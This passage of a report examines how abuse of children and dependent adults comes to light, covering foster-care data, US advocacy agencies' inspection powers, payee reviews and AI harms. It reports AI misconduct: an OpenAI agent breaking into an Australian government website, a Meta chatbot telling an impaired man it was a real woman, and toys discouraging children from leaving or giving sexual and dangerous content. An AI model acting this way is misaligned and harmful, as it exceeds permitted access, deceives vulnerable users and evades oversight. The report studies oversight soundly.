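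Comparisons between states are not much more reliable. Massachusetts recorded 23 victimisations per 100,000 days, about eight times Wisconsin's 2.8. The District of Columbia recorded one victimisation all year. ACF adjusts for some things states cannot control, such as children's ages, before it ranks them, and it rates Oregon worse than the nation and the District of Columbia better. But rates also depend on how each state defines maltreatment. According to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Foster Care Improves but Still Ranks Below Other States*, Oregon applies a lower threshold than other states and investigates a wider range of people, which raises its rate.

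A state therefore looks worse on this measure if it investigates more reports and believes more children, and better if it loses reports. While Rilya was missing, she would have added nothing to the numerator of Florida's rate, because nobody had substantiated any maltreatment, but her days would still have counted in the denominator, making Florida look very slightly safer.

Some states also can't tell where the abuse they know about is happening. *Many States Lack Information To Monitor Maltreatment in Residential Facilities* (2024), a survey of every state's child welfare agency by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that many had missing or incomplete information. Eight states could not say whether a single facility had had several incidents, and 14 could not provide figures across a chain of facilities, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *States lacking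 in behavioral facility oversight, federal report finds*. ABC News' *States fail to track abuses in foster care facilities* reported that nearly 50,000 children live in residential facilities, and that a handful of large companies run many of the ones a Senate committee had investigated.

A state that can't group incidents by facility or owner may treat each one as a separate problem, as the north Wales councils did, even if it investigates each report well.

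Disability Scoop's *Government Watchdog Raises Concerns About Abuse At Residential Facilities* describes GAO's finding that facilities interpret "maltreatment" differently, which leads some to report too many incidents and others too few. In 2022 GAO recommended that the health department help states share what works in preventing and dealing with maltreatment in these facilities. The department agreed but had not acted when GAO later testified on the subject.

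### What asking children achieves

The Dutch questionnaire probably found more abuse than the professionals did because it asked about particular acts, whereas a caseworker may ask only whether everything is all right. It probably also helped that the person with the laptop was a stranger who had no say in where the adolescent lived, and that the answers were anonymous, so a teenager could describe what had happened without setting off an investigation.

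Anonymity is also the method's main weakness, because nobody could act on the answers. The researchers gave each adolescent a leaflet on where to get help, but the adolescent had to take any further step. A caseworker who hears about abuse can act to rescue the child, but a child who knows that has a reason to keep quiet.

If several residents of the same children's home report abuse anonymously, an agency can send investigators there without knowing which residents reported it. This doesn't work in a foster family with one or two children, because the foster parents would know at once who had reported it.

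Biehal and her colleagues recommend that social workers see children alone, regularly, and sometimes away from the placement. Regular visits should help because a child who says nothing at first may talk once the social worker is familiar. They also give the social worker earlier visits to compare with. Frequent changes of social worker would undo both advantages. Repeated private visits are a sensible idea, but neither the British nor the Dutch study tested whether they lead more children to speak.

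More questioning would also produce more allegations that investigators cannot resolve. In the detailed British figures, 43% of foster care allegations already ended that way. Foster carers who have done nothing wrong can lose a child and remain under suspicion. Some would presumably give up fostering, leaving agencies with fewer homes. The Dutch researchers discarded the answers of 12 of 341 adolescents as implausible or mechanical, including claims of more than 100 perpetrators. That is a small share for a survey, but a caseworker might have to investigate each such answer.

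### Children who cannot or will not answer

Euser and her colleagues did not question anyone under 12, although most Dutch foster children are younger than that. The professionals knew of far fewer victims among the younger foster children, around two of the seven. Younger children may suffer less sexual abuse, or adults may notice less of it, and the study cannot show which. For a baby, the only evidence is what an adult can observe, such as weight, bruises, a missed vaccination or a change in how she reacts to being picked up.

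The researchers also left out adolescents with intellectual disabilities because the questionnaire would have been too hard for them. These children made up 17% of the children the professionals had worked with but 24% of the known victims. In related work, the same team found that professionals knew of 9.8 victims per 1,000 children in care with a mild intellectual disability, nearly three times the rate for other children in care. The questionnaire therefore missed a group at higher risk. Simpler questions, pictures or a communication device might reach some of them, but a child who needs a carer to set up the device would struggle to use it to report that carer.

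Even adolescents who could answer withheld some information. Of those who reported sexual abuse, 46% would not state their relationship to the perpetrator. They were filling in an anonymous form that nobody they knew would read, so an investigator who needed a name would have learned less.

Fear of losing a placement must account for some of this silence, and the British figures suggest the fear is realistic. When investigators confirmed an allegation in foster care, the authority permanently removed the child in 56 to 63% of cases. It removed 13 to 16% of children even when the allegation was not substantiated. A child who reports abuse could therefore be separated from a sibling in the same home or from friends at school. In residential care, by contrast, fewer than one in five confirmed allegations led to a young person's removal, so a child who reported a member of staff would usually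 go on living in the same building.

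## Outside visitors with a legal right to enter and inspect

A foster child's social worker belongs to the agency that chose the home, so the worker has a stake in what the child says about it. An outside visitor has no such stake, but she needs a legal right to enter because a carer with something to hide can otherwise turn her away. In the United States, the main bodies with this right are the 57 Protection and Advocacy agencies (P&As), legal advocacy organisations for disabled people that cover every state and territory. Congress set up the system in 1975, after the exposure of abuse at Willowbrook, a New York state institution for people with intellectual disabilities.

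### Willowbrook

Willowbrook State School was an overcrowded institution on Staten Island, New York, for children and adults with intellectual disabilities. Senator Robert Kennedy toured it in 1965 and publicly compared it to a snake pit, but conditions were still terrible six years later. In January 1972 Michael Wilkins, a doctor whom Willowbrook had just dismissed, used a key he had kept to let in the television reporter Geraldo Rivera. Rivera's film showed naked, filthy residents in dark, crowded rooms. Parents sued that year, and in 1975 the state agreed to move most of the residents to smaller homes.

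Willowbrook fits the claim about outsiders fairly well, since a dismissed doctor and a journalist forced the state to act. But they got in only because the doctor still had his key. The new agencies would have a legal right to enter.

### What a P&A may do, and when

In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Access to records* and the rules that follow it set out the powers of protection and advocacy systems (P&As) over services for people with developmental disabilities. Similar rules on entry, reproduced by FindLaw, cover people with mental illness.

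| Power | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Enter a facility and talk to residents in private, as routine monitoring | Nothing, provided the visit is at a reasonable time, which includes normal working and visiting hours |
| Enter to investigate, and interview residents, staff and others who may know about an incident | A complaint, a reported incident, probable cause to suspect abuse or neglect, or possible imminent danger |
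| Read the records of someone who cannot give permission and has no guardian, or whose guardian is the state | A complaint or probable cause |
| Read a ward's records although the guardian has refused or not replied | A complaint or probable cause, once the P&A has tried to reach the guardian and offered to help |
| Read records without asking anyone's consent | Probable cause to believe the person is in serious and immediate danger, or the person's death |

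The provider must produce records within 24 hours in the most urgent cases and within three business days in the others. A resident or guardian can also give permission.

Under the fourth row, a P&A can proceed even when a guardian refuses consent, which a nursing home ombudsman may be unable to do. The P&A first needs some grounds, which can come from a newspaper article or from something a visitor notices on a routine visit.

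Other rules make it harder for a provider to interfere. A P&A doesn't have to say which resident it wants to see or why. If a provider claims that an interview would disrupt someone's treatment, it must produce a doctor's written statement within 24 hours. If the two sides still can't agree, an independent doctor decides, at the provider's expense. The P&A must also keep confidential the names of people who report abuse, which would have been of some help to Alison Taylor in Gwynedd. According to a federal notice on GovInfo, a 2000 law strengthened access to providers' records.

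The powers have limits. Under the mental health rules, a P&A must try to make sure that guardians know about its monitoring, and except in an emergency it can't take formal action for a ward without appropriate consent. A visitor may therefore find that a ward badly needs a dentist but be unable to bring a case for her without that consent. The rules also concern service providers. According to Lexaris, they define a "facility" broadly enough to include nursing homes, homeless shelters and jails, but the definition probably doesn't cover a relative's home.

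A right to enter doesn't mean that anyone will visit. Congress extended the P&A system to people with mental illness in 1986, about 18 years before the state's P&A helped a ward leave the Kansas group home in 2004. The home had no licence, so it may not have been on anyone's list of places to inspect.

P&As also have a lot of other work. Disability Rights Florida's *2025 Case and Financial Data* lists 1,043 new cases for one of the largest states, including education and employment cases. About 146 concerned abuse and neglect, and about 271 were reviews of representative payees, which P&As have done for the Social Security Administration since 2018.

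### How Social Security chooses payees for review

Congress passed the law behind these reviews after several notorious cases. In a letter to the P&As about the programme, Democratic senators Gillibrand and Wyden (2025) mention the Iowa turkey plant, the Ayudando thefts and a payee who held four people captive in a boiler room while stealing their benefits. Slides published by NAPSA (2020), the national association for Adult Protective Services, trace the programme's history to the Iowa case.

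According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Representative Payee Reviews and Educational Visits* (2024), P&As conducted 6,763 reviews in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. Social Security uses four methods to select payees for review.

| Type of review | Which payees | What prompts it | Reviews, 2019–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | Individuals serving 15 or more people, organisations serving 50 or more, and those allowed to charge a fee | The calendar, every three to four years | 2,355 |
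| State institution | State mental institutions | The calendar, at least every three years | 88 |
| Predictive model | Smaller payees | Characteristics that suggest a higher risk of misuse | 3,647 |
| Targeted | Payees whose performance or suitability is in question | An event that raised the question | 673 |

Only the targeted reviews, about 10% of the total, respond to a known or suspected problem. The other 90% are police patrols in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and can find abuse that nobody has reported. None is a random check, though. The periodic reviews cover nearly all large payees, so their results could show how common misuse is among organisations of that size. The predictive model selects the small payees that look worst, so the results of those reviews can't be applied to the rest.

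The company in Iowa would still be too small for a periodic review today. A reviewer would come only if the model flagged it or someone complained.

Most payees will never see a reviewer. In September 2023, about 5.6 million payees managed $77.9 billion a year for 7.7 million people. P&As interviewed 3,745 payees in 2023–24, or roughly one in 1,500, according to the National Disability Rights Network, which trains and supports the P&As (NDRN, 2025). Many of the payees interviewed were large, so together they served 222,862 people, nearly 3% of everyone with a payee.

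Reviewing every payee would be extremely expensive. Grants to P&As for the year to July 2021 came to $25.9 million, or about $8,600 for each review or visit carried out in roughly the same period. At that price, reviewing every payee once would cost some $48 billion. Most payees handle one person's money and would be cheaper to review than a large organisation, but visiting them all would still be unaffordable at any plausible price.

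### What reviewers look at and what they find

The Social Security Administration's *Representative Payee Site Reviews conducted by Protection and Advocacy System* lists four questions for a review: whether the payee has met the person's current needs, accounted for all the money, looked after any savings properly and complied with the reporting rules. Reviewers go through financial records and interview the payee, a sample of the beneficiaries and, where relevant, a guardian or another third party. In 2023–24 they held 18,680 interviews with beneficiaries and third parties, about five for every payee.

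The interviews are the main advantage over Minnesota's court audits, which examine only money. A payee's records may show $300 for groceries, but the beneficiary can say whether any food arrived. Gillibrand and Wyden mention problems with housing, utilities, food and vision care that P&As have uncovered by talking to beneficiaries.

In the programme's first year, 2018–19, P&As interviewed 1,384 payees, and NDRN reported these results:

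- Four out of five payees had at least one deficiency.
- 730 payees, about 53% of those interviewed, needed a corrective action plan from the P&A.
- In 61 cases the payee was a "conduit", who passed the benefits straight on and provided no service.
- Reviewers flagged 46 payees, about 3%, for suspected financial misuse or concerns about health and safety.

Like Minnesota's auditors, the reviewers found mistakes nearly everywhere and serious concerns in a small minority of cases. A deficiency can be as minor as a late form or the wrong name on a bank account. The 3% figure is closer to what worried Congress, but it combines misuse with safety concerns, and both were only suspected at that stage.

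Abuse by some of the 46 payees may already have been reported, because the figures combine every type of review. P&As carried out 71 targeted reviews in the 2019 financial year, which overlaps with most of the programme's first year. All 46 payees could have come from those 71 reviews, though that is unlikely. Without results for each type of review, we can't tell how much the scheduled visits found on their own.

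### Sixteen reviews out of thirty

When a P&A finds a problem, it drafts a corrective action plan and sends it to NDRN, which approves it and passes it to Social Security. Once Social Security also approves it, the P&A writes to the payee and waits for evidence of compliance. NDRN and Social Security then approve a final report. P&As follow up problems with account names, late accountings and record-keeping, while Social Security is responsible for all other problems.

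The inspector general's auditors took a random sample of 30 completed reviews to see whether anyone had resolved the problems. In 16, the P&A, Social Security or both had not taken the required action or had left no record of it. P&As had failed to document their follow-up in 10 of the 16, and the auditors found no evidence that Social Security had taken the required action in 15. Because the sample was so small, the true share of unresolved reviews could be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

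Some of the unresolved issues were minor, such as an out-of-date address. But in one case a P&A had reported that a payee moved a beneficiary's money into the payee's own operating account, which is much how Ayudando's managers stole from their clients. The auditors found no evidence that Social Security had asked the payee about the transfer.

Social Security also fell behind on the "educational visits" that come before reviews. P&As are supposed to visit each new organisation that charges a fee early on, to check that it understands its duties. The auditors looked at 100 of these organisations and found that 74 had not had the visit on time. Social Security blamed a slow start to the programme, the pandemic and a software error that miscalculated due dates.

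More recent delays may be worse. Gillibrand and Wyden wrote in October 2025 that Senate staff had received reports of significant delays at most of Social Security's regional offices, reportedly after cuts to the agency's workforce. One P&A had several cases of abuse or neglect that needed immediate action, and one of them was still waiting after five months. The senators were relaying reports from the field and asking every P&A for figures, so their letter does not measure the delays.

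### Who pays the visitor

Protection and advocacy agencies (P&As) don't work for the payee or the facility, so neither can fire them over an unwelcome report. But they depend on the government, much more when they review payees than when they use their own powers.

| | P&A using its own powers | P&A reviewing a payee |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the place or payee | The P&A | Social Security, which must also approve any review a P&A proposes |
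| Who chooses the people to interview | The P&A | Social Security selects the sample of beneficiaries |
| Notice | None required | The P&A schedules the interviews |
| Who decides what to do about a problem | The P&A can go to licensing bodies, police or prosecutors | Social Security must approve corrective action |
| Publication | The P&A can publish its findings if it protects people's identities | Social Security reviews publications first |

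Social Security appointed the payees that P&As review, so a bad report on a payee is also awkward for the agency that receives it. Gwynedd's managers were in the same position when Taylor complained about Dodd. There is no sign that Social Security has suppressed findings, but it controls enough of the process that neglect or a shortage of staff can have the same effect.

A funder can also restrict an inspector's other work. Song (2026) reported in *This White House Plan Threatens Funding That Helps Disabled Americans Vote* on a proposed rule that would ban the use of federal grants for voter registration drives. The rule threatens the voting work of Disability Rights Nebraska and more than 50 similar groups. The proposal isn't about abuse, but an organisation that relies on federal money has reason to be careful about criticising federal agencies.

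To be independent, an inspector therefore needs to work for someone other than the carer. She also needs to be able to choose at least some of her own visits, see people alone, get records from someone other than the person under suspicion, and take urgent findings to a body that had no part in appointing the carer. Her funding should also be hard to cut when her findings embarrass someone.

### Court visitors

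Adults under guardianship often live in private homes, where a P&A's right to enter facilities is of little help. A court visitor can go to these homes on the judge's behalf. The visitor may be a paid investigator, as in California, or a volunteer. Texas law requires the state's specialised probate courts to run visitor programmes and to use volunteers as far as possible.

Outside visitors have found abuse in California and Alaska. The Alaskan visitor, who found overcharging, had orders to examine the bills. A volunteer whom the court asked only whether the ward seemed comfortable could easily have missed it.

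New York City would need about 1,450 volunteers, each making one visit a month, to see its 17,411 wards once a year. It would also need an accurate list of those wards. Teaster and colleagues found that few states could report how many guardianships were under court oversight at a given time. One state's courts marked a case as "closed" as soon as they appointed the guardian, which is when the need for visits begins.

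A court visitor is independent of the guardian but not of the court, which chose that guardian. She usually can't sue, so if the judge ignores her report, she can do much less about it than the lawyers at a protection and advocacy (P&A) agency could.

### Notice, timing and slow neglect

Advance notice of a visit should matter most for things a carer can quickly put right. A carer who knows a visitor is coming can fill the fridge and tell the ward what to say. He can't restore ten kilograms of lost weight in a few days, and three years of bank statements are hard to invent, although Ayudando's finance chief forged statements every year. Notice also gives the payee time to find the records and makes it more likely that the beneficiary will be at home.

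P&As' unannounced investigations usually follow a complaint or some other sign of trouble, so they should find more abuse than scheduled payee reviews even if surprise makes no difference. Comparing the two therefore would not show how much notice matters. A fair test would take payees already due for a periodic review and randomly choose which of them to warn.

How often visitors come may matter more than whether they give warning. If abuse lasts a year and a visitor comes every three years, as in Alaska, the chance of a visit during the abuse is about one in three. If the visitor recognises abuse only half the time, the chance of detection drops to about one in six. Theft is easier to detect later, because bank statements still show last year's withdrawals. But with reviews every four years, a payee who started stealing at a random point would have two years on average before the next review.

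Slow neglect is harder to see in an hour, because a visitor who has never met the ward can't tell whether he has declined unless she can read his earlier weights and medical notes. P&As have a right to regular private contact with residents, and can get medical records once they have consent or sufficient grounds for concern. A payee reviewer who returns after four years may see a different sample of beneficiaries, and may not have met any of them before.

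The inspector general's audit checked whether P&As and Social Security followed the rules, not whether beneficiaries were safer afterwards. To find that out, Social Security could select several hundred small payees at random, review half of them now and the other half in two years, and compare how the two groups' beneficiaries are doing just before the second round. Social Security could also use the first round to estimate how much misuse among small payees goes unreported, and to test whether its predictive model finds misuse more often than random selection does.

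## How harm by AI systems to children and dependent adults came to light

A Protection and Advocacy lawyer can enter an institution and talk to a resident alone, but nobody has an equivalent right to check on a child's conversations with a chatbot. The company under suspicion usually holds the fullest record of those conversations on its servers, much as a guardian holds the ward's bank statements. An outsider generally needs the family's permission or a court order to read it.

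Often one company, the developer, builds an AI system and another, the deployer, puts it into use. OpenAI is both when it offers ChatGPT to the public. When a toymaker puts an OpenAI model in a teddy bear, the toymaker is the deployer, and each company can assume the other is checking what the bear tells children.

### Arkansas: people who knew what they had lost

In the oldest case, the Arkansas Department of Human Services started using an algorithm in January 2016 to decide how many hours of help at home a disabled or elderly person on Medicaid should get with dressing, bathing and similar tasks. The algorithm, which did not use machine learning, replaced the judgment of nurses, who had made these decisions for decades.

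The people affected noticed because their carers came for fewer hours, and some went to Legal Aid of Arkansas, which provides free lawyers. One of those lawyers says about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts (Common Dreams, 2025). Some clients got bedsores or lay in their own waste because nobody was there to help them.

Judges believed the recipients fairly quickly. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) describes a ruling that year that the department had not given adequate notice of the change. One of the plaintiffs was 90. An administrative hearing officer also overturned the cut for one recipient, Ledgerwood, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. This official check worked, but it helped one person and left the algorithm in place for everyone else.

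Ledgerwood and six others then sued in state court, alleging an average cut of 43%. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order in their favour in 2017, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In May 2018 the trial judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. A week later he again ordered it to stop, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported. The supreme court later overturned an order holding the department in contempt.

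The courts based these rulings on notice and procedure. They did not determine how many people had lost hours they needed, so the evidence for the scale of the harm still comes from recipients and their lawyers. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures to settle a later suit over cuts in the same programme, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). Legal aid lawyers in Nebraska have since brought a similar case, which the National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* describes.

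The Arkansas recipients had advantages that most wards lack. They knew how many hours of care they used to get, could describe how the cuts had affected them, and found a lawyer who charged nothing. The lawyers could also see that many separate complaints had the same cause.

### nH Predict: a tool that no single family could see

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that older Americans can choose instead of standard Medicare. After a hospital stay, a plan may pay for the patient to recover in a nursing home, and it decides when to stop paying. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict to estimate how many days a recovery should take. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others.

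Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in spring 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for almost a year of care themselves, until he died. They noticed in 2022 that something was wrong, but they couldn't tell from one refusal how the insurer was treating thousands of other patients.

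In 2023, the health news organisation STAT reported that employees were under pressure to use the tool to cut costs. Internal documents showed that naviHealth's target for that year was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. The Lokkens and a second family sued in November 2023, in the same week as one of STAT's investigations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*. They allege that the insurer let the tool override doctors and counted on patients' "impaired conditions, lack of knowledge, and lack of resources" to prevent appeals. UnitedHealth has said that the tool does not make coverage decisions. The case was still in court in October 2026, and Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

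News stories often repeat the families' claim that the tool has a "90% error rate". That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and the families also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has checked the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%.

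An official audit had found a wider problem before STAT's stories and the lawsuit. In April 2022, the health department's inspector general published a review of a random sample of refusals by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage companies. About 13% of the refused requests for advance approval were for care that met Medicare's rules. The auditors did not single out nH Predict, but they found wrongful refusals without waiting for anyone to complain.

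Federal investigators have also looked at refusals of nursing home care that patients did appeal. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, about 95% of these refusals were reversed across the plans, and 97% were reversed for requests that naviHealth handled. The two rates are too close to show much about whether this tool made worse decisions than other insurers' methods, but they suggest that many patients who never appealed would have won.

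### Chatbots: what parents found afterwards

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. She sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into a romantic attachment and had not responded properly when he talked about suicide. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle her suit and several others. The settlement does not establish what caused her son's death.

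Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in California in April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and helped him plan. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm content while he was alive. If so, OpenAI had better information than his parents did, but nobody reported the danger to a person who could have helped.

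In both cases, relatives raised the alarm only after a death led them to read the messages. Parents of a living teenager may not know the conversations exist, and many would hesitate to read a 16-year-old's private messages even if they did. Sherri Brown could phone her brother in Iowa and ask about his savings, but a parent who asks how school was will hear about a chatbot only if the child mentions it.

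In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document setting out what the company's chatbots could say allowed them to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Because the rule itself was the problem, the reporters didn't need to find a child who had had such a conversation. No parent could have discovered the rule by reading one child's messages.

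The same month, Reuters reported on a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. A Meta chatbot had assured him that it was a real woman and invited him to visit. He fell on the way and died of his injuries. Of these cases, his is the closest to that of a ward with dementia. It became public because his relatives had access to his messages, gave them to Reuters and were willing to talk to a reporter.

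### Toys: testers standing in for children

Three-year-olds leave no messages on a phone, so the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had adults play the child. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group's researchers bought four toys with chatbots inside. One could not stay connected to the internet, so they fully tested the other three: Curio's Grok (a stuffed rocket), a robot called Miko 3, and Kumma, a teddy bear that the Chinese company FoloToy sold for $99.

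The testers set the age to five on toys that had an age setting. They asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, and told the toys they were leaving to see whether the toys would try to keep them. They kept some conversations going for between ten minutes and an hour because chatbot safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI, which developed Kumma's default model, GPT-4o, had publicly acknowledged this general weakness in August 2025, before PIRG published its findings.

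In short conversations, all three toys mostly avoided mature subjects. Grok kept to its limits in long conversations too, and Miko 3 retained so little from one question to the next that its conversations had little chance to drift. Kumma did much worse. It explained where to find knives, pills and matches, and in longer conversations it described sexual practices in detail and introduced others that the tester had not mentioned.

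Miko 3 had a different fault. When a tester said they wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. It answered "very sad" when asked how it would feel if the user left.

The toys' answers varied from one attempt to the next, and PIRG acknowledges that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way its testers did. The tests therefore show what the toys could say, but not that any child heard it. This is weaker evidence than a documented case of harm, but PIRG could gather it without waiting for a child to be harmed.

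The companies reacted quickly. OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy stopped selling all its products while it carried out a safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. But Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare* reported that Kumma was back on sale about a week later. AFP reported that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance. FoloToy says it has strengthened its safeguards and quotes a PIRG follow-up that called the bear "better behaved".

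Before the suspension, OpenAI had told PIRG that it monitored its services for violations. Whether or not that monitoring had detected the problem with Kumma, OpenAI had not yet cut FoloToy off. In *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears*, Landymore pointed out that other bears advertised as running on OpenAI's models stayed on sale, and asked whether the company acted only after bad publicity.

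An AI developer may also not know which toys use its models. PIRG later found similar faults in the Alilo Smart AI Bunny. According to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with the bunny's maker and had seen no traffic from its web domain. In March 2026 PIRG reported finding more than 20 toys that used OpenAI's models. According to da Costa's summary of the findings, *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, major AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card.

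### The 2026 retest

PIRG tested seven toys for its next report, published in November 2026. All seven gave some information about where to find dangerous objects, and two gave instructions for lighting a match, according to CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*.

| Toy | Earlier tests | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Discussed sex at length and said where to find knives and matches | Improved |
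| Miko 3 | Sometimes discouraged the user from leaving | No longer clingy; parents can switch off the chatbot |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Discussed sex | Discussed sex again; safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes |
| GoLabs AI Panda | Not among the four toys of 2025 | Discussed sex; safeguards weakened after 30 to 40 minutes |

ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026) and KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* report improvements in AI toys after outside testing. This is some evidence that such testing makes products better, at least when the maker expects another test. However, Alilo's toy failed again when it was retested.

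The panda also had a fault that a short test would have missed. It could resume a conversation a month later, and once its safeguards had weakened, switching it off and on did not restore them. A teenager could therefore change how it talked to a younger sister who played with it later.

Reporters also tested AI toys themselves. NBC News tried three of Amazon's best-selling ones in November 2026, and one described historical atrocities in graphic detail. Amazon, Walmart, Target and Macy's stopped selling it. In December Amazon began removing children's AI toys until it had approved them, a rule it had previously reserved for products such as fire extinguishers and life jackets, according to Infobae's *Amazon retira juguetes con IA debido a los riesgos de seguridad* (2026). Months earlier, a local television reporter had tested the Alilo toy, which at first refused to tell him where to find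 matches but then did, according to WPXI's *Amazon pulls AI toys until proven safe* (2026).

These alarms led to action within days or weeks, whereas in north Wales Alison Taylor waited more than 13 years for what she had told the police to be accepted. Anyone with $99 could buy the bear and repeat the test, so officials and retailers didn't have to take PIRG's word against the manufacturer's. A retailer can also stop selling a toy without proving that it harmed anyone.

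### What developers and regulators found first

The best-documented case of a developer finding wrongdoing by its own AI system did not involve a child or dependent adult. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending when it broke into an Australian government website and opened non-public files. The website publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had read patients' records.

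Documents released to the Australian parliament allow an unusually exact account of what followed, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out.

| Step | Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| | 19 June | The agent broke into the website |
| Notice | By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the break-in after a review of billions of agent runs |
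| Report | 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public |
| Be believed | 15 September | Government staff confirmed the weakness |
| Act | 15 September | They took the website offline |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the problem and at least 29 more to tell the people affected. The government agency saw the email after about a day and a half and needed four more days to confirm the problem. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. Detection by a developer therefore does not guarantee disclosure. OpenAI already knew about the problem during the second delay, which was the longest one it could have avoided simply by writing an email.

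Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He apologised, and agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This counts in favour of monitoring by developers, because the victim, a government agency with a round-the-clock security centre, had noticed nothing for 12 weeks, and only OpenAI had the logs that revealed what its agent had done.

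But The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI found the Australian break-ins in a review that followed an outside event, the revelation that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an American technology company.

Kwon said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests and had told the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in Australia. Outsiders can't check that search because they don't have the transcripts.

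Developers could search their logs for harm to children in much the same way, but it would be harder because such harm may not leave a technical trace as a break-in does. A conversation that slowly makes a 13-year-old lonelier may contain no single message that a filter would flag, and the developer may not know that the user is 13.

Regulators have sometimes acted before any parent sued. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app gave children unsuitable replies. The authority relied on tests of the app but also cited press reports, so journalists helped bring the problem to light. Murray and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers, but that order came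 in September 2025, after the Garcia and Raine suits and Reuters' story about Meta.

### Who raised the alarm

Counted by first alarm, the cases look like this. A few of them rest on allegations that no court or investigator has confirmed.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas care hours | The people affected, through legal aid lawyers | Courts found that the state gave inadequate notice |
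| nH Predict | Journalists; relatives had objected to individual refusals | Undecided in October 2026 |
| Character.AI | A mother, after her son's death | Settled without a finding |
| ChatGPT | Parents, after their son's death | OpenAI disputes the claims |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Journalists, from an internal document | Meta confirmed the document |
| Man in New Jersey | His family, through journalists | The messages exist; no court has linked them to his death |
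| Kumma | A consumer group | OpenAI found a breach of its policies |
| Toys tested in 2026 | A consumer group and journalists | Retailers removed several toys |
| Replika | A regulator, which also cited press reports | The regulator restricted the app |
| Australian Medicare website | The developer | OpenAI confirmed the break-in |

A regulator raised the alarm in one of the nine cases that involved children or dependent adults, and a developer in none. In the other eight, the alarm came from relatives, journalists, a consumer group or the people affected. These cases fit the claim about outsiders better than GAO's guardianship cases do, where courts and their appointees raised more of the known first alarms.

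Ten cases are very few, though, and the table includes only cases that someone made public. OpenAI may have cut off other toymakers before FoloToy without saying so publicly. The 2022 audit of insurance refusals shows that official checks can find problems early when someone funds them. It isn't in the table because it covered refusals in general, not an AI system.

Because the logs are private, cases that nobody noticed also stay hidden. Garcia's and the Raines' teenagers typed their messages and left them on a device their parents could search. A small child who talks to a stuffed panda leaves nothing for a parent to read, and a woman with dementia may not remember the conversation an hour later.

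## Building independent detection for AI systems whose users cannot complain

Small children, adults with advanced dementia and people with severe intellectual disabilities need someone else to notice when an AI system harms them. Some people who could describe the harm also need this, because a carer set up the account, holds the password and can delete the conversations. A 15-year-old in a group home or a ward whose guardian bought her a companion chatbot may be in this position.

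### How far an AI provider resembles a guardian

A woman who lives alone may do most of her talking to a chatbot, and nobody else hears those conversations. The company that runs the chatbot decides which of them count as incidents and writes any report, much as a guardian writes his own accounting. Such a user resembles a person under guardianship in that she depends on the company, deals with it in private and can't check what it reports about itself.

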